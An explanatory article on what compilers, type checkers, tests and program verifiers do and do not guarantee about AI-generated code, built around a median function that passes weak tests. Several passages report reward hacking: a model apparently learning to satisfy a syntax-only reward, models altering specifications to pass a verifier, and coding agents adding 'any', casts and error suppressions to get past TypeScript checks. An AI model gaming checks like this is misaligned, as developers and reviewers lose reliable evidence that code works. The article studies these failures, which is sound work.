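# What compilers, type checkers and tests certify about AI-generated code

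## What it means for generated code to be correct

In code generation, an AI model writes a computer program, usually from instructions in ordinary English. Models now produce more code than people can read line by line, so other software does much of the checking. A compiler translates a program into a form the machine can run, or reports an error if it can't. A type checker looks for operations on the wrong kind of data, such as adding a number to a name. A test runs the program on some inputs and compares its outputs with the expected ones. AI developers use the same tools to score and train their models. A program that passes tends to count as correct, though sometimes it isn't.

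A very small function shows the gap. Suppose someone asks for the median of a non-empty list of numbers: the middle value once the numbers stand in order, or the mean of the two middle values when the length is even. A model answers with this Python:

```
def median(xs):
    return xs[len(xs) // 2]
```

The expression `len(xs) // 2` halves the length of the list and rounds down. Python counts positions from zero, so the function returns the middle element of the list without sorting it first. Three tests came with the request: [7] should give 7, [1, 2, 3] should give 2, and [1, 4, 6, 8, 9] should give 6. The function passes all three because each list is already sorted and has an odd length.

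The function returns 1 on [3, 1, 2], whose median is 2, and 3 on [1, 2, 3, 4], whose median is 2.5. If the numbers are all different and the length is even, the function is always wrong, because it returns an element of the list and the median falls strictly between the two middle values. If the length is instead an odd number n and the order is random, the function is right with probability 1/n.

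### Specification and functional correctness

Calling the function wrong requires a specification, which is a statement of what a program must do on every allowed input. In *Abstract Interpretation*, an overview of a mathematical theory of program analysis, Cousot distinguishes "what the program executions actually do" from "what the program executions are supposed to do". The specification describes the second. It may be written down or exist only in the head of the person who asked for the code.

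Whether a program is correct depends partly on which inputs its specification allows. The request above covers only non-empty lists, so a median function that crashes on an empty list still meets it. The same function would be incorrect for the median exercise on the site Invent with Python, which requires the function to return None for an empty list.

A program is functionally correct if its behaviour matches its specification on every allowed input. A single such input on which they disagree, called a counterexample, shows that the program is not functionally correct. The input [3, 1, 2] is a counterexample for the function above.

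Machine-learning papers often use "correct" more loosely. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced OpenAI's Codex model and HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems. Until then, most researchers had scored generated code by how closely its text matched a reference solution. This works badly because programs with different text can behave identically, and Chen and colleagues found that wrong programs often matched the reference more closely than right ones did. They argued for running the code instead, and counted a program as functionally correct if it passed a set of unit tests, which are small tests of a single function. HumanEval has an average of 7.7 unit tests per problem.

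This was an improvement on comparing text, but by that usage the median function above is functionally correct because it passes its three tests. Chen and colleagues report that Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each, where "solved" means that the program passed the tests. The figure therefore includes any incorrect program that passed and excludes any correct program that failed.

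Written specifications can also be wrong. The instructions for HumanEval's median problem give 15.0 as the median of [-10, 4, 6, 1000, 10, 20]. The middle two numbers when sorted are 6 and 10, so the correct median is 8.0. The problem's tests expect 8.0, so a model that follows the example will fail them.

Code can meet its written specification and still not do what the person wanted. *The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) treats this as the deeper difficulty. It argues that tests and scoring rules are stand-ins for intent, and that people often cannot state their full expectations until a counterexample exposes something they left out. For example, someone who asks for a median function may not have thought about empty lists before the program crashes on one.

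### Checks and their two errors

A check is any mechanical procedure that accepts or rejects a program, such as a compiler, a type checker, another analyser or a test run. A check certifies a property if every program it accepts has that property, given stated assumptions. These assumptions are usually mundane, for instance that the checking tool has no bugs, but the guarantee depends on them.

A check can be wrong about functional correctness in two ways. A false pass is an incorrect program that the check accepts, like the median function that passed its three tests. A false failure is a correct program that the check rejects. If someone had copied the mistaken 15.0 from HumanEval's instructions into the tests, every correct median function would have been a false failure.

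The usual names for these errors can be confusing because "false positive" has two opposite meanings. The Qwen Team and many papers on training code models count a pass as the positive result, so they use the term for an incorrect solution that passes the tests. Cousot counts a reported bug as the positive result and uses the term for a false alarm, where the tool warns of a violation that no run of the program can produce, which is a false failure.

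A check's false-pass and false-failure rates are informative mainly when considered together, because a check can avoid all false failures by accepting everything, or all false passes by rejecting everything.

### One property everywhere, or everything in a few places

Checks also differ in which properties they cover. Lecture slides from the University of Washington compare the claim that a function f returns a non-negative value with the claim that it returns the absolute value of its argument. The first claim is weaker and easier to establish. A tool might prove it for every possible input without showing that f computes the intended result.

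The median function has a property of this narrow kind in that it never reads outside a non-empty list. If the list has n elements, with n at least 1, then n // 2 is at least 0 and less than n, so the position exists. This proof covers every non-empty list, which is infinitely many inputs, but it doesn't show whether the element at that position is the median.

The three tests, by contrast, compare the function's output with the full correct answer. Each test catches any mistake on its input, but there are only three inputs. Even together, the proof and the tests don't rule out the wrong function, because neither checks the value the function returns for an unsorted list.

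*Static and dynamic analysis* (Ernst, 2003) describes a trade-off between the two approaches. Static analysis examines a program's text without running it. Its guarantees hold for all runs, but the properties it guarantees tend to be weak. Dynamic analysis, which includes testing, runs the program and observes exactly what happens, but the results may not carry over to other runs. *Static Program Analysis*, the lecture notes by Møller and Schwartzbach, likewise explains that testing may reveal errors but cannot show their absence, while static analysis can cover all executions if it approximates.

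Ernst points out that testing would be as trustworthy as proof if it observed every possible execution, and that the only obstacle is the number of executions. A deterministic function of two true-or-false inputs has four possible input combinations, so four tests with the right expected answers are enough to show whether it is correct. A function on lists of numbers has too many possible inputs to test them all.

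### Rice's theorem

No check can read any program and decide without error whether it is functionally correct. This follows from a theorem about the sets of numbers that programs can generate, which Rice (1953) proved in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*. In its usual modern form, the theorem applies to any property of what programs do, as opposed to how their text looks, that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can take an arbitrary program and always determine, correctly and in finite time, whether it has the property.

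The theorem has to be restricted to properties of a program's behaviour, such as whether it returns the median of every list, because some properties of a program's text are easy to decide. For example, a simple search can determine whether the text contains the word "sorted".

The proof for the median rests on the halting problem, which is to tell, for every program, whether it eventually stops or runs forever. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can do this. Suppose that a perfect median checker exists. For any program D, we can write a new function that first runs D, throws away the result, then sorts its list and returns the median. This function is correct if D stops and incorrect if D runs forever, because then it never returns anything. Checking the function would therefore tell us whether D stops. Since no procedure can do that for every D, the perfect median checker cannot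 exist. Brown University's *Topics in Programming Languages*, a course on program analysis, gives the general argument in much the same way. Nothing in it depends on medians, so it also rules out perfect checkers for sorting functions or payroll programs.

Every automatic check on behaviour therefore has at least one of the limitations Cousot lists: it may fail to terminate on some programs, miss errors (false passes), or raise false alarms (false failures). Many tools are deliberately designed to make only one of the last two kinds of mistake. The Brown University slides describe algorithms "that are wrong in a predictable way", such as an analyser that answers "yes" only if the program definitely halts, so that "no" means only that it might not.

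Another approach is to restrict which programs can be written. The theorem applies to languages that can express any computation, but some languages are deliberately weaker. Dhall, a language for configuration files, does not allow a function to call itself, so the halting problem does not arise. As a result, Dhall's checker rejects some programs that would have run without problems. Type checkers in ordinary languages also reject some harmless programs in order to exclude certain errors from the programs they accept.

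Rice's theorem rules out only a single procedure that works for all programs, and Rice himself noted that special methods will exist for particular functions. A person can still prove a specific median program correct, or refute the one above with a list of three numbers. Program verifiers attempt such proofs by checking a program against a formal specification, written in a logical language. They accept the program only if they can complete a proof that covers all inputs.

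Models can learn to write code that a verifier accepts. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), by a team from UC Berkeley and AWS AI Labs, describes training with a verifier in the loop. On code-generation tasks held out from training, the share of programs the verifier accepted rose from 66.1% to 93.5% on the benchmark DafnyBench and from 56.3% to 100% on SWE-Proof. The team also needed a separate audit to reject answers that changed the specification or assumed what they were meant to prove. A valid proof shows that the program meets its specification on every input, which is far more than a compiler or a handful of tests can show. But the verifier takes the specification as given, so if the specification contained an error like HumanEval's 15.0, a program could satisfy it fully and still be wrong.

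### How a check becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, writes a group of programs for each programming task. A harness runs each program against the tests and scores it. A simple harness in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a program 1.0 if it passes all the tests, and 0.0 if it fails any test or runs for longer than three seconds. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy to make high-scoring programs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks*, a survey by Masud, Wasi and colleagues (2026), describes a common family of methods that rate each program relative to the others in its group, typically by subtracting the group's average score and dividing by its standard deviation. If two programs out of eight pass, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43,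 so each passing program gets about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. If all eight pass or all eight fail, every program gets zero and the group provides no training signal.

The time limit is one of the compromises that Rice's theorem makes necessary. No harness can determine in general whether a slow program will finish, so this one times out after three seconds, even though a correct but slow program will sometimes score zero.

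Larger tasks are judged the same way, with a more elaborate test harness. The Qwen Team builds such tasks from real changes to projects on the code-hosting site GitHub, and keeps a test script only if it fails on the code before the human fix and passes afterwards. The team notes that this does not guarantee that the tests match the instructions. In the median example, if the old code returned the first element of the list, the three tests would fail on it, since [1, 2, 3] would give 1, and would pass on a correct median function. The tests would therefore be kept, even though they would also accept the function that never sorts.

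In training, that function would earn the same 1.0 as a correct one. This scoring error would not average out over many attempts, the way random noise in the scores might, because "the same wrong program passes the same weak tests" every time the policy produces it (*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, 2026).

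## What successful compilation guarantees

A program usually has to compile before a harness can run tests on it. Some training setups also reward compilation, or just its first steps, because that takes less computation than running tests. A successful compile shows more in some languages than in others, because some compilers check far more.

### What each step can reject

Rust, a language designed to prevent many memory errors, has one of the stricter compilers in common use. Rust's *Overview of the compiler* describes how the compiler turns source code into an executable file. A lexer first groups the characters into tokens, such as names, numbers and brackets, and rejects a program with an unclosed quotation mark. A parser then arranges the tokens into a syntax tree, which records how they fit together, and rejects a program with a missing bracket. Name resolution connects each name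 with its declaration, so it catches a misspelled variable.

The static checks come next, beginning with the type checker. An exhaustiveness check then rejects any `match` expression (which chooses an action based on a value) that doesn't cover every possible value. The borrow checker enforces rules about which parts of a program may use a piece of data, and for how long. For example, it rejects a function that returns a reference to one of its own local variables, because the variable no longer exists once the function ends.

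These checks also reject some correct programs. A median function might divide the length of the list by two and `match` on the remainder, with one action for 0 and another for 1. No other remainder is possible, but the exhaustiveness check uses only the number's type. The compiler rejects the function until someone adds a case that can never run.

The compiler then translates the program into machine code, and few programs fail at this stage. The last step, linking, joins separately compiled pieces and libraries into one executable. It fails if one of them calls a function that none of them defines.

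Linking can also succeed when two files give different types for the same function. Suppose one C file defines `median` to return a fractional number, and another declares that it returns a whole number. C forbids this, but *Ghosts and Demons* (Uecker, 2026), a paper for the C standards committee, points out that most implementations don't check types across files. The program links, and may then misread the result.

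### How much compilers check in different languages

Python checks much less in advance. It compiles a program to bytecode, simple instructions that the Python interpreter then runs. In *ast.parse fails to trigger SyntaxWarning that normal execution does*, the Python developer Storchaka (2020) lists seven stages of compilation. The parsing function `ast.parse` performs only the first three. According to Python's documentation, `ast.parse` accepts the one-line program `return 42`. The full compiler rejects it because `return` has to be inside a function. The later stages also catch a `break` outside a loop.

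Even the full compiler leaves many mistakes for later. It accepts this median function, in which the second `xs` has become `sx`:

```
def median(xs):
    return sorted(xs)[len(sx) // 2]
```

Python looks up a mistyped name such as `sx` only when the line containing it runs, because another part of the program might define that name before anything calls the function. If nothing has defined it, every call fails. In Rust, the same typo would stop compilation.

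C compilers check names and types, but the language has many rules that they needn't enforce. The draft standard from WG 14 (2022), the C standards committee, requires a message only when a program breaks a syntax rule or one of the rules it labels constraints, and the compiler may translate the program anyway. Other errors, such as following a null pointer (an address that points to nothing), cause undefined behaviour, which means the draft "imposes no requirements" on what happens. The program may crash, give a wrong answer or appear to work. The C++ draft also has rules for which "no diagnostic is required" (*General principles*), so a C++ program can compile successfully and still break the language's rules.

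Rust and Haskell compilers reject far more programs. Haskell compilers infer a type for every expression and reject the program if the types don't fit together, although GHC, the main one, by default accepts functions that don't handle every case. But a median function that never sorts its list still compiles in both languages, with the body `xs[xs.len() / 2]` in Rust and `xs !! div (length xs) 2` in Haskell.

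### When the machine code can differ from the source

When people say that a program compiles, they often confuse the claim that the source obeys the language rules that the compiler enforces with the claim that the machine code does what the source specifies. The second claim is true only if the compiler is correct and the source is free of undefined behaviour, because the language doesn't define what a program with undefined behaviour should do.

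This C function is an attempt to find out whether a number can grow by one without exceeding the largest value of its type:

```
int can_grow(int size) {
    return size + 1 > size;
}
```

Overflow of a signed integer is undefined behaviour in C, so the compiler may ignore the one case in which it happens here. That case is the largest value an `int` can hold, which is 2,147,483,647 for the usual 32 bits. The comparison is true for every other value, so the compiler can replace the whole body with `return 1`. On most processors, adding one to the largest value wraps around to −2,147,483,648, so a programmer who knows this would expect the function to return 0 in that case.

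The LLVM Project Blog's *What Every C Programmer Should Know About Undefined Behavior #2/3* (2011) shows the same optimisation in a function that reads a file into memory. The function uses a comparison like this one to stop if the size overflows, but the compiler may delete the comparison, which probably leaves a security hole. The check would still appear in the source, and tests would reveal the problem only if one of them used exactly the largest size. Comparing `size` directly with the largest integer avoids the problem.

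C leaves signed integer overflow undefined so that compilers can produce faster code. *What Every C Programmer Should Know About Undefined Behavior #1/3* (2011) gives the example of a loop that counts from 0 up to and including N. Because the compiler may assume that overflow can't happen, it can conclude that the loop runs exactly N+1 times and optimise it accordingly. The compiler option `-fwrapv` makes signed integers wrap around instead, but this prevents such optimisations.

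Compilers can't reject all programs with undefined behaviour, since it often depends on the input. `can_grow` is harmless until someone passes it the largest integer. The LLVM Project Blog describes several tools that find some cases, but none that can show a large codebase to be free of them. The C23 standard lists more than 200 kinds of undefined behaviour. By March 2026 the committee had voted to remove 36 of them from the next version, Uecker reports, but many of the rest are memory errors that are difficult or resource-intensive to detect in existing code.

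### CompCert's theorem

CompCert, a C compiler for safety-critical software, comes with a computer-checked mathematical proof that it translates programs correctly. According to its manual, the theorem is roughly that if CompCert compiles a source program without reporting an error, the observable behaviour of the compiled code improves on one of the source program's allowed observable behaviours.

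Observable behaviour means the program's input and output, its accesses to variables marked "volatile", and whether and how it ends. The theorem refers to "one of" the allowed behaviours because C leaves some choices open, such as the order in which a program evaluates a function's arguments.

"Improves on" covers source programs that go wrong. If S runs into undefined behaviour, C must match it up to that point and may then do anything. This is stricter than the C standard. GNU's *Basics of Integer Overflow* notes that under the standard, the misbehaviour "can even precede the overflow". CompCert also treats signed overflow as wrapping around, so `can_grow` works as intended when compiled with it, but reading outside an array is still undefined.

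The theorem doesn't guarantee that the compiler will accept any particular program. *A formally verified compiler back-end* (2009) points out that a compiler that always reported an error would count as verified, although it would be useless. The theorem also doesn't cover running time or memory use, so the compiled program could be too slow for its purpose.

CompCert's proof covers 15 translation passes, including all the optimisations, and its manual puts the verified share of the compiler's algorithms at about 90%. The unverified part includes some early simplifications of the source. Separate, unverified programs do the preprocessing, assembling and linking. The guarantee also applies only to whole programs compiled with CompCert, according to its website, so it doesn't cover a program that links in a library from another compiler.

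Errors have turned up in the unproved parts of CompCert. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) describes one in the code that writes out instructions as text. CompCert chose the right instruction for multiplying two numbers and adding a third, but sometimes printed the numbers in the wrong order. Another error, in the code for copying blocks of memory, affected four types of processor. The faulty programs compiled, assembled and linked without any error messages. Even so, CompCert has done much better than ordinary compilers in tests with random programs.

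A compiler correctness proof like CompCert's is most useful together with a proof about the source. If someone has proved that a C program meets its specification, CompCert's theorem implies that the compiled code meets it too. Without a proof about the source, the program may contain mistakes, and a correct compiler will preserve them.

### Parsing and static checks as rewards

Developers can train a model with checks that don't run its code at all. Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*, compared five rewards on four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Qwen2.5-Coder and Seed-Coder write code from left to right. DiffuCoder and Dream-Coder are diffusion models, which start from a row of blanks and fill it in over many steps. The team trained each model with each reward on 1,438 hard programming problems, using a group-relative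 method and a single random seed. The rewards were:

- Format: 1 if the answer contains any code to extract, and 0 otherwise.
- Syntax: 1 if the code parses, and 0 otherwise.
- Static checking: the code's score from Pylint, a tool that looks for likely errors and poor style, scaled to lie between 0 and 1.
- Similarity: how closely the code resembles a reference solution in its text and its syntax tree.
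- Execution: the share of tests that the code passes.

The team then gave each model one attempt at every problem in five benchmarks. These were HumanEval, another set of short problems called MBPP, versions of both with extra tests (HumanEval+ and MBPP+), and LiveCodeBench, which has more recent and varied problems. The HumanEval scores were:

| Reward | Qwen2.5-Coder | Seed-Coder | DiffuCoder | Dream-Coder |
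|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.884 | 0.848 | 0.652 | 0.701 |
| Format | 0.884 | 0.841 | 0.622 | 0.640 |
| Syntax | 0.896 | 0.841 | 0.494 | 0.665 |
| Similarity | 0.866 | 0.841 | 0.689 | 0.640 |
| Static checking | 0.854 | 0.854 | 0.677 | 0.738 |
| Execution | 0.915 | 0.848 | 0.591 | 0.683 |

The syntax reward lowered DiffuCoder's HumanEval score from 0.652 to 0.494, or 26 fewer problems solved out of 164. This reward gives full marks to anything that parses, even `return 42`. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that DiffuCoder learned to satisfy the reward at the expense of solving problems, though they didn't test this. A single bad run is a less likely explanation, because the syntax reward lowered DiffuCoder's score on all five benchmarks each time they trained it, on easy and then on medium problems. The reward had much smaller effects on the other models' HumanEval scores.

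The study's main conclusion is that static checking is "a strong alternative to the execution-based reward". Across four models and five benchmarks, static checking did better than execution in 12 comparisons and worse in seven, with one tie. But many of the differences are tiny. For Seed-Coder, none of the five is larger than 0.006, and the difference on HumanEval comes from a single problem.

Static checking scored higher on MBPP for all four models, by 0.005 to 0.010, but for none of them on MBPP+, which adds tests to the same problems. Some of its apparent advantage on MBPP may therefore come from incorrect programs that passed the smaller set of tests.

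A few differences are large enough to take more seriously. On HumanEval, static checking beat execution by 0.086 for DiffuCoder and 0.055 for Dream-Coder, while execution won by 0.061 for Qwen2.5-Coder. But the format reward, which requires only that the output contain some code, changed Dream-Coder's score by 0.061, and with one seed we can't tell how much of any such change is chance. The team repeated the comparison on easy and medium training problems for Qwen2.5-Coder and DiffuCoder. Execution did better in 13 of those 20 comparisons and static checking in five.

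Pylint's score also partly reflects style. With its default settings, Pylint takes marks off the unsorted median function for having no docstrings, which are short descriptions of what code does. Adding them would raise the reward without changing what the function returns.

The saving in training time is clearer, but only for the two models that write from left to right. Training with the execution reward took 2.06 times as long as with the fastest rewards for Qwen2.5-Coder and 1.93 times as long for Seed-Coder, while static checking took about as long as the fastest. For the diffusion models, where static checking had its largest leads, all the rewards took similar amounts of time. The best case for static checking is Seed-Coder, where it roughly matched the execution reward in about half the time.

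## What a type checker guarantees

Generated code that fails to compile often fails at type checking. In *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, Mündler, He and colleagues (2025) had open-weight models write programs in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript with static types. On average, 94% of the compile errors were type errors and 6% were syntax errors.

A type describes the values an expression can produce, such as numbers, strings (pieces of text) or lists of numbers. A program is well typed if the checker can give every expression a type without breaking the language's rules. For example, a function that expects a number must receive one.

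### Type soundness

A type system is sound if well-typed programs never run into certain errors. Milner proved this for a small language in *A Theory of Type Polymorphism in Programming* (1978), and summed it up by saying that well-typed programs cannot "go wrong". In his mathematical description of the language, a program produces a special value called "wrong" only when it uses something other than true or false as the condition of an "if", or calls something that isn't a function. He proved that a program with a given type can only produce values of that type. Since "wrong" has no type, no well-typed program produces it. The theorem still allows programs that run forever, because they never produce a value.

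Wright and Felleisen (1994), in *A Syntactic Approach to Type Soundness*, found a method that extends more easily to languages with features such as exceptions. They treated running a program as rewriting it one step at a time. The textbook chapter *Type Safety* presents the modern version of the proof, which has two parts:

- Preservation: if an expression has type T and takes one step, the result also has type T.
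- Progress: if an expression has type T, it is either a finished value, such as 7, or able to take another step.

Take the expression (1 + 2) + 4 in a language where only numbers can be added. Since 1 and 2 are numbers, 1 + 2 has type number, and so does the whole expression. One evaluation step turns it into 3 + 4, which still has type number, as preservation requires. Since 3 + 4 isn't a finished value, progress guarantees another step, which gives 7.

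The expression (1 + "two") + 4 has no type, so the checker rejects it. If it ran anyway, it would get stuck, meaning it isn't a value but no rule gives a next step. Preservation and progress together guarantee that a well-typed program never gets stuck. They don't guarantee that its answer is right. If the programmer meant to multiply 1 by 2 but typed a plus sign, (1 + 2) + 4 is still well typed and evaluates to 7.

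The errors a type checker rules out depend on the language. The usual typing rule for division gives 3 / 0 the type number, even though it has no result. A stronger type system can rule out division by zero, but *Type Safety* notes that this is hard to do without rejecting too many programs. Most languages instead check for zero when the program runs and report an error. The progress theorem then allows a third outcome, in which the expression stops with a defined error. Many languages handle reading past the end of a list the same way, so a well-typed program can still crash.

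Milner's type checker rejects some harmless programs. He gives the example of a function that takes another function f and a pair (a, b), and returns (f(a), f(b)). If f reverses lists, this would work even when a is a list of numbers and b is a list of words, but the checker requires a and b to have the same type. Milner thought this was the main limitation of his system, but after nearly two years of use he also called the checker a "valuable filter" for programming errors.

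### A wrong median with the right type

In TypeScript, the median function that never sorts its list looks like this:

```
function median(xs: number[]): number {
    return xs[Math.floor(xs.length / 2)];
}
```

The first line declares that `xs` is a list of numbers and that the function returns a number. The length of the list is a number, so half of it rounded down is also a number, and the type checker accepts it as a position in the list. The element at that position is a number, so the function is well typed. A function that always returns 0 is also well typed, and both have the same type as a correct median function.

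Adding a sort may not help. A function that returns `[...xs].sort()[Math.floor(xs.length / 2)]` sorts a copy of the list and takes the middle element, but JavaScript's default sort compares numbers as text, which puts 10 before 9. The type checker accepts this version too, even though it returns 10 for [10, 9, 1] instead of the median, 9.

Biagiola, Cesario and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation*, measured how often generated programs compile but fail their tests. They gave six models a TypeScript version of HumanEval with 159 problems, and ran each model ten times. These are the averages at a setting with little randomness (temperature 0.1):

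| Model | Compiled | Passed all tests |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 91.8% | 35.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 92.6% | 58.4% |
| Gemma-2-27B | 98.3% | 70.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 98.1% | 82.3% |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 98.3% | 74.8% |
| CodeLlama-34B | 92.6% | 50.3% |

For Gemma-2-2B, at least 56 of every 100 programs compiled and then failed a test. For Qwen-2.5-32B, the figure was about 16. Compile rates are also a poor guide to which model is better. Programs from three of the models compiled about 98% of the time, but their pass rates ranged from 70.4% to 82.3%. These models are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and stronger ones have less room for a gap between compile rate and pass rate on problems this easy.

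### Types that exclude more wrong programs

The type "list of numbers to number" describes a median function only loosely. More informative types rule out more programs, and generic types are the most common example. A function with the generic type `[a] -> a`, in Haskell's notation, takes a list whose elements have any type `a` and returns one value of that type. The same code has to work for every element type, so it can't add two elements, compare them or create a new one. If it returns a value, that value must be an element of the list, and which element it returns can depend only on the list's length.

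This follows from a general result called parametricity, which goes back to the computer scientist John Reynolds. Let f be any function of type `[a] -> a`, and let g be any function that converts values of one type into values of another. Write map(g, xs) for the list we get by applying g to every element of xs. Parametricity implies that converting the elements before or after applying f makes no difference:

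f(map(g, xs)) = g(f(xs))

Now take any list xs of length n, and let g convert a position i into the element of xs at that position. Applying g to each element of the list of positions [0, 1, ..., n−1] gives xs itself, so:

f(xs) = g(f([0, 1, ..., n−1]))

If f returns k on the list [0, 1, ..., n−1], it returns the element at position k of every list of length n. One test can therefore settle infinitely many cases. For example, if f returns 1 on [0, 1, 2], it returns the middle element of every three-element list. The argument assumes that f returns without an error and can't check the type of its input at runtime. TypeScript functions can check types with `typeof`, so generic types guarantee less in TypeScript.

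No correct median function can have the type `[a] -> a`, because a function of that type can't compare elements, and the median is at position 1 in [1, 2, 3] but position 2 in [3, 1, 2], counting from 0. If the programmer doesn't declare a type for the version that doesn't sort, a Haskell compiler will infer `[a] -> a`. An attentive programmer could take that as a sign that the function never compares its elements. But if the programmer declares that it takes a list of decimal numbers and returns a decimal number, the compiler accepts the declaration, because it is a special case of the generic type.

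Refinement types attach a condition to an ordinary type. The type of a position in xs might be "an integer that is at least 0 and less than the length of xs", and the type of a divisor might be "a number other than 0". Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *TyFlow* that a type system can in theory enforce any safety property that is decidable, meaning that an algorithm can always check it.

Verification languages go further and let programmers state everything a function should do. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier, and Verus is a verifier for Rust. In Dafny, `requires` introduces a condition on the input and `ensures` introduces a condition on the result:

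```
method Median(xs: seq<int>) returns (m: int)
    requires |xs| % 2 == 1
    ensures m in xs
{
    m := xs[|xs| / 2];
}
```

This is the unsorted median again, for lists of odd length, and it meets its specification. The proof covers every such list, but it shows only that the result is in the list, because the specification is too weak. A full specification would add that fewer than half of the elements are smaller than m and fewer than half are larger. On [3, 1, 2] the function returns 1, and two of the three elements are larger, so the verifier would reject the function. A specification can also be vacuous. If the `requires` line specified a list of negative length, no input would satisfy it, and the verifier could accept any code.

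### Deliberate holes

The usual soundness theorem applies only to programs that are "well typed in their entirety", as *A Logical Approach to Type Soundness* (2024) points out. Many real programs aren't, because practical languages let programmers switch off type checking in places. TypeScript has a type called `any` for this purpose. A value of type `any` can go almost anywhere, and the checker doesn't object:

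```
const xs: number[] = JSON.parse('["3", "1", "2"]');
const next: number = median(xs) + 1;
```

`JSON.parse` turns text into data, and its declared result type is `any`, so the checker accepts the result as a list of numbers even though it is a list of strings. The `median` function returns the string "1", and JavaScript joins this to the number 1 to make "11". The variable `next` now contains a string, though its type is `number`, and no error has appeared.

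TypeScript has other ways around the checker. A cast such as `x as number` makes the compiler treat `x` as a number without any check at run time. A non-null assertion, written as an exclamation mark after a value, makes the compiler assume the value isn't missing. The comment `@ts-expect-error` suppresses the errors on the next line. These features make it easier to add types to old JavaScript code, or to handle data whose type only becomes clear at run time.

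Python takes a similar approach, called gradual typing. Type annotations are optional, and Python ignores them when it runs a program. Separate tools such as mypy and pyright check them. By default, mypy doesn't check the body of a function that has no annotations.

The checkers also need type information about any library the program uses. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (2026) describes using mypy and pyright to find library features that a model had made up. The researchers generated stubs, files that list the types of a library's functions, and considered them critical for this task.

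Models can add the missing annotations. *Prompt Less, Infer More* (2026) reports that general-purpose coding assistants can do this better than specialised tools, though they need many model calls. In *Automated Type Annotation in Python Using Large Language Models*, Bharti and Jalote (2025) had four OpenAI models annotate 6,000 pieces of Python code. Mypy found no errors in 65.9% of GPT-4o-mini's results and in about 88.6% of those from each of the other three models. The annotations that passed were consistent with the code but could still be uninformative, since a model could get a very high score by giving everything the type `Any`, Python's version of `any`.

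Some evidence suggests that coding agents use these holes more than people do. *Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (Lee, Ul Hassan and Hindle, 2026) compared 545 pull requests (proposed code changes) by AI agents with 269 by people, all involving TypeScript types. The agents added `any` an average of 2.16 times per pull request, compared with 0.24 times for people. The agents also used more casts and non-null assertions.

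The ninefold difference may exaggerate the agents' tendency to avoid type checks, because Lee and colleagues counted per pull request rather than per line of code. If the agents' changes were larger, they would contain more of everything, and the agents did also use more of the advanced type features that make checking stricter. Cursor added `any` about 2.5 times as often as it removed it, while GitHub Copilot removed it more often than it added it. The data come from October 2025 or earlier, so they don't cover the current agents.

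Lee and colleagues were surprised that projects accepted 45.8% of the agents' pull requests and only 25.3% of people's. They suggest that reviewers may be letting type problems through. But projects also rejected 42.6% of the agents' pull requests and only 2.6% of people's, which seems to leave about 72% of people's pull requests without a decision. Of the pull requests that did get a decision, projects accepted about 52% of the agents' and 91% of people's.

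Suppressing an error can also be the right choice. *AgenticTyper* (2026) describes a system in which agents add types to old JavaScript projects. If an agent can't fix a type error without changing what the program does, it suppresses the error with `@ts-expect-error` and an explanation. It also marks real bugs for a person to review. After each edit, the system converts the code back to plain JavaScript and compares it with the original, so an agent can't quietly change the program to satisfy the checker.

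### Enforcing types while the model writes

A type checker normally examines a finished program. Mündler and colleagues' method, type-constrained decoding, checks types while a language model is still writing the code. The model writes in short pieces called tokens, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The method picks a token and checks whether the program so far, including that token, could still become a well-typed program. If it couldn't, the method sets that token's probability to zero and picks again.

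Suppose the model has written `parseInt(num`, where `num` is a number and `parseInt` expects a string. CodeLlama-34B continued with `, 10)`, which is valid syntax but a type error. The method can't reject `num` itself, because an operation on a number can still produce a string. It searches the operations available on numbers and finds that `.toString` is a function that returns a string. It therefore rules out `, 10)` but allows `.toString()`, which CodeLlama then generated.

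Mündler and colleagues found that this more than halved the number of compile errors. When models wrote new code or translated it from another language, the share of programs that passed their tests rose by only 3.5% to 5.5% in relative terms, so a model that had solved 60% of problems would now solve about 62% or 63%. A small gain makes sense if most wrong programs are already well typed. When models repaired code that didn't compile, the average gain was 37%.

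Biagiola and colleagues tested the same method on the same six models and found that it made the results worse. They generated about 57,000 programs for HumanEval and 47,000 for MBPP, using three temperature settings. Unconstrained models had the higher pass rate in all 24 comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in 22. At temperature 0.1 on HumanEval, the constraint lowered Qwen-2.5-32B's pass rate from 82.3% to 72.3% and Gemma-2-2B's from 35.7% to 32.0%. CodeLlama-34B's programs compiled more often with the constraint (94.9% instead of 92.6%) but passed their tests less often.

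The main problem seems to be that the constraint covers only part of TypeScript. It doesn't support imports, programmer-defined types, or calls to functions that appear later in the file. Biagiola and colleagues ran the constraint's type checker on 4,231 programs that Gemma-2-2B had written without the constraint and that the TypeScript compiler accepted. It rejected 982 of them, or 23%.

One of these programs counts palindromes, numbers that read the same in both directions. It calls a function, `isPalindrome`, and defines it further down. With the constraint on, the model could write `is` but not the rest of the name, because the function had not been defined yet. It completed the name as `isNaN`, a built-in function that tests whether something is not a number. The program was well typed but wrong. In other cases, the model repeated itself until it ran out of time or tokens.

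An ordinary type checker that rejects a good program wastes one attempt, but when the checker constrains generation, a mistaken rejection also changes everything the model writes afterwards. At temperature 0.1, the constrained programs were significantly less probable under the model's predictions in about 22% of tasks and significantly more probable in only 2%. Running out of time or tokens explains at most 3.5 of the 10 points that Qwen-2.5-32B lost. The replication used ten runs per setting and found an effect in the same direction every time, which is a good reason to doubt that this version of the method helps.

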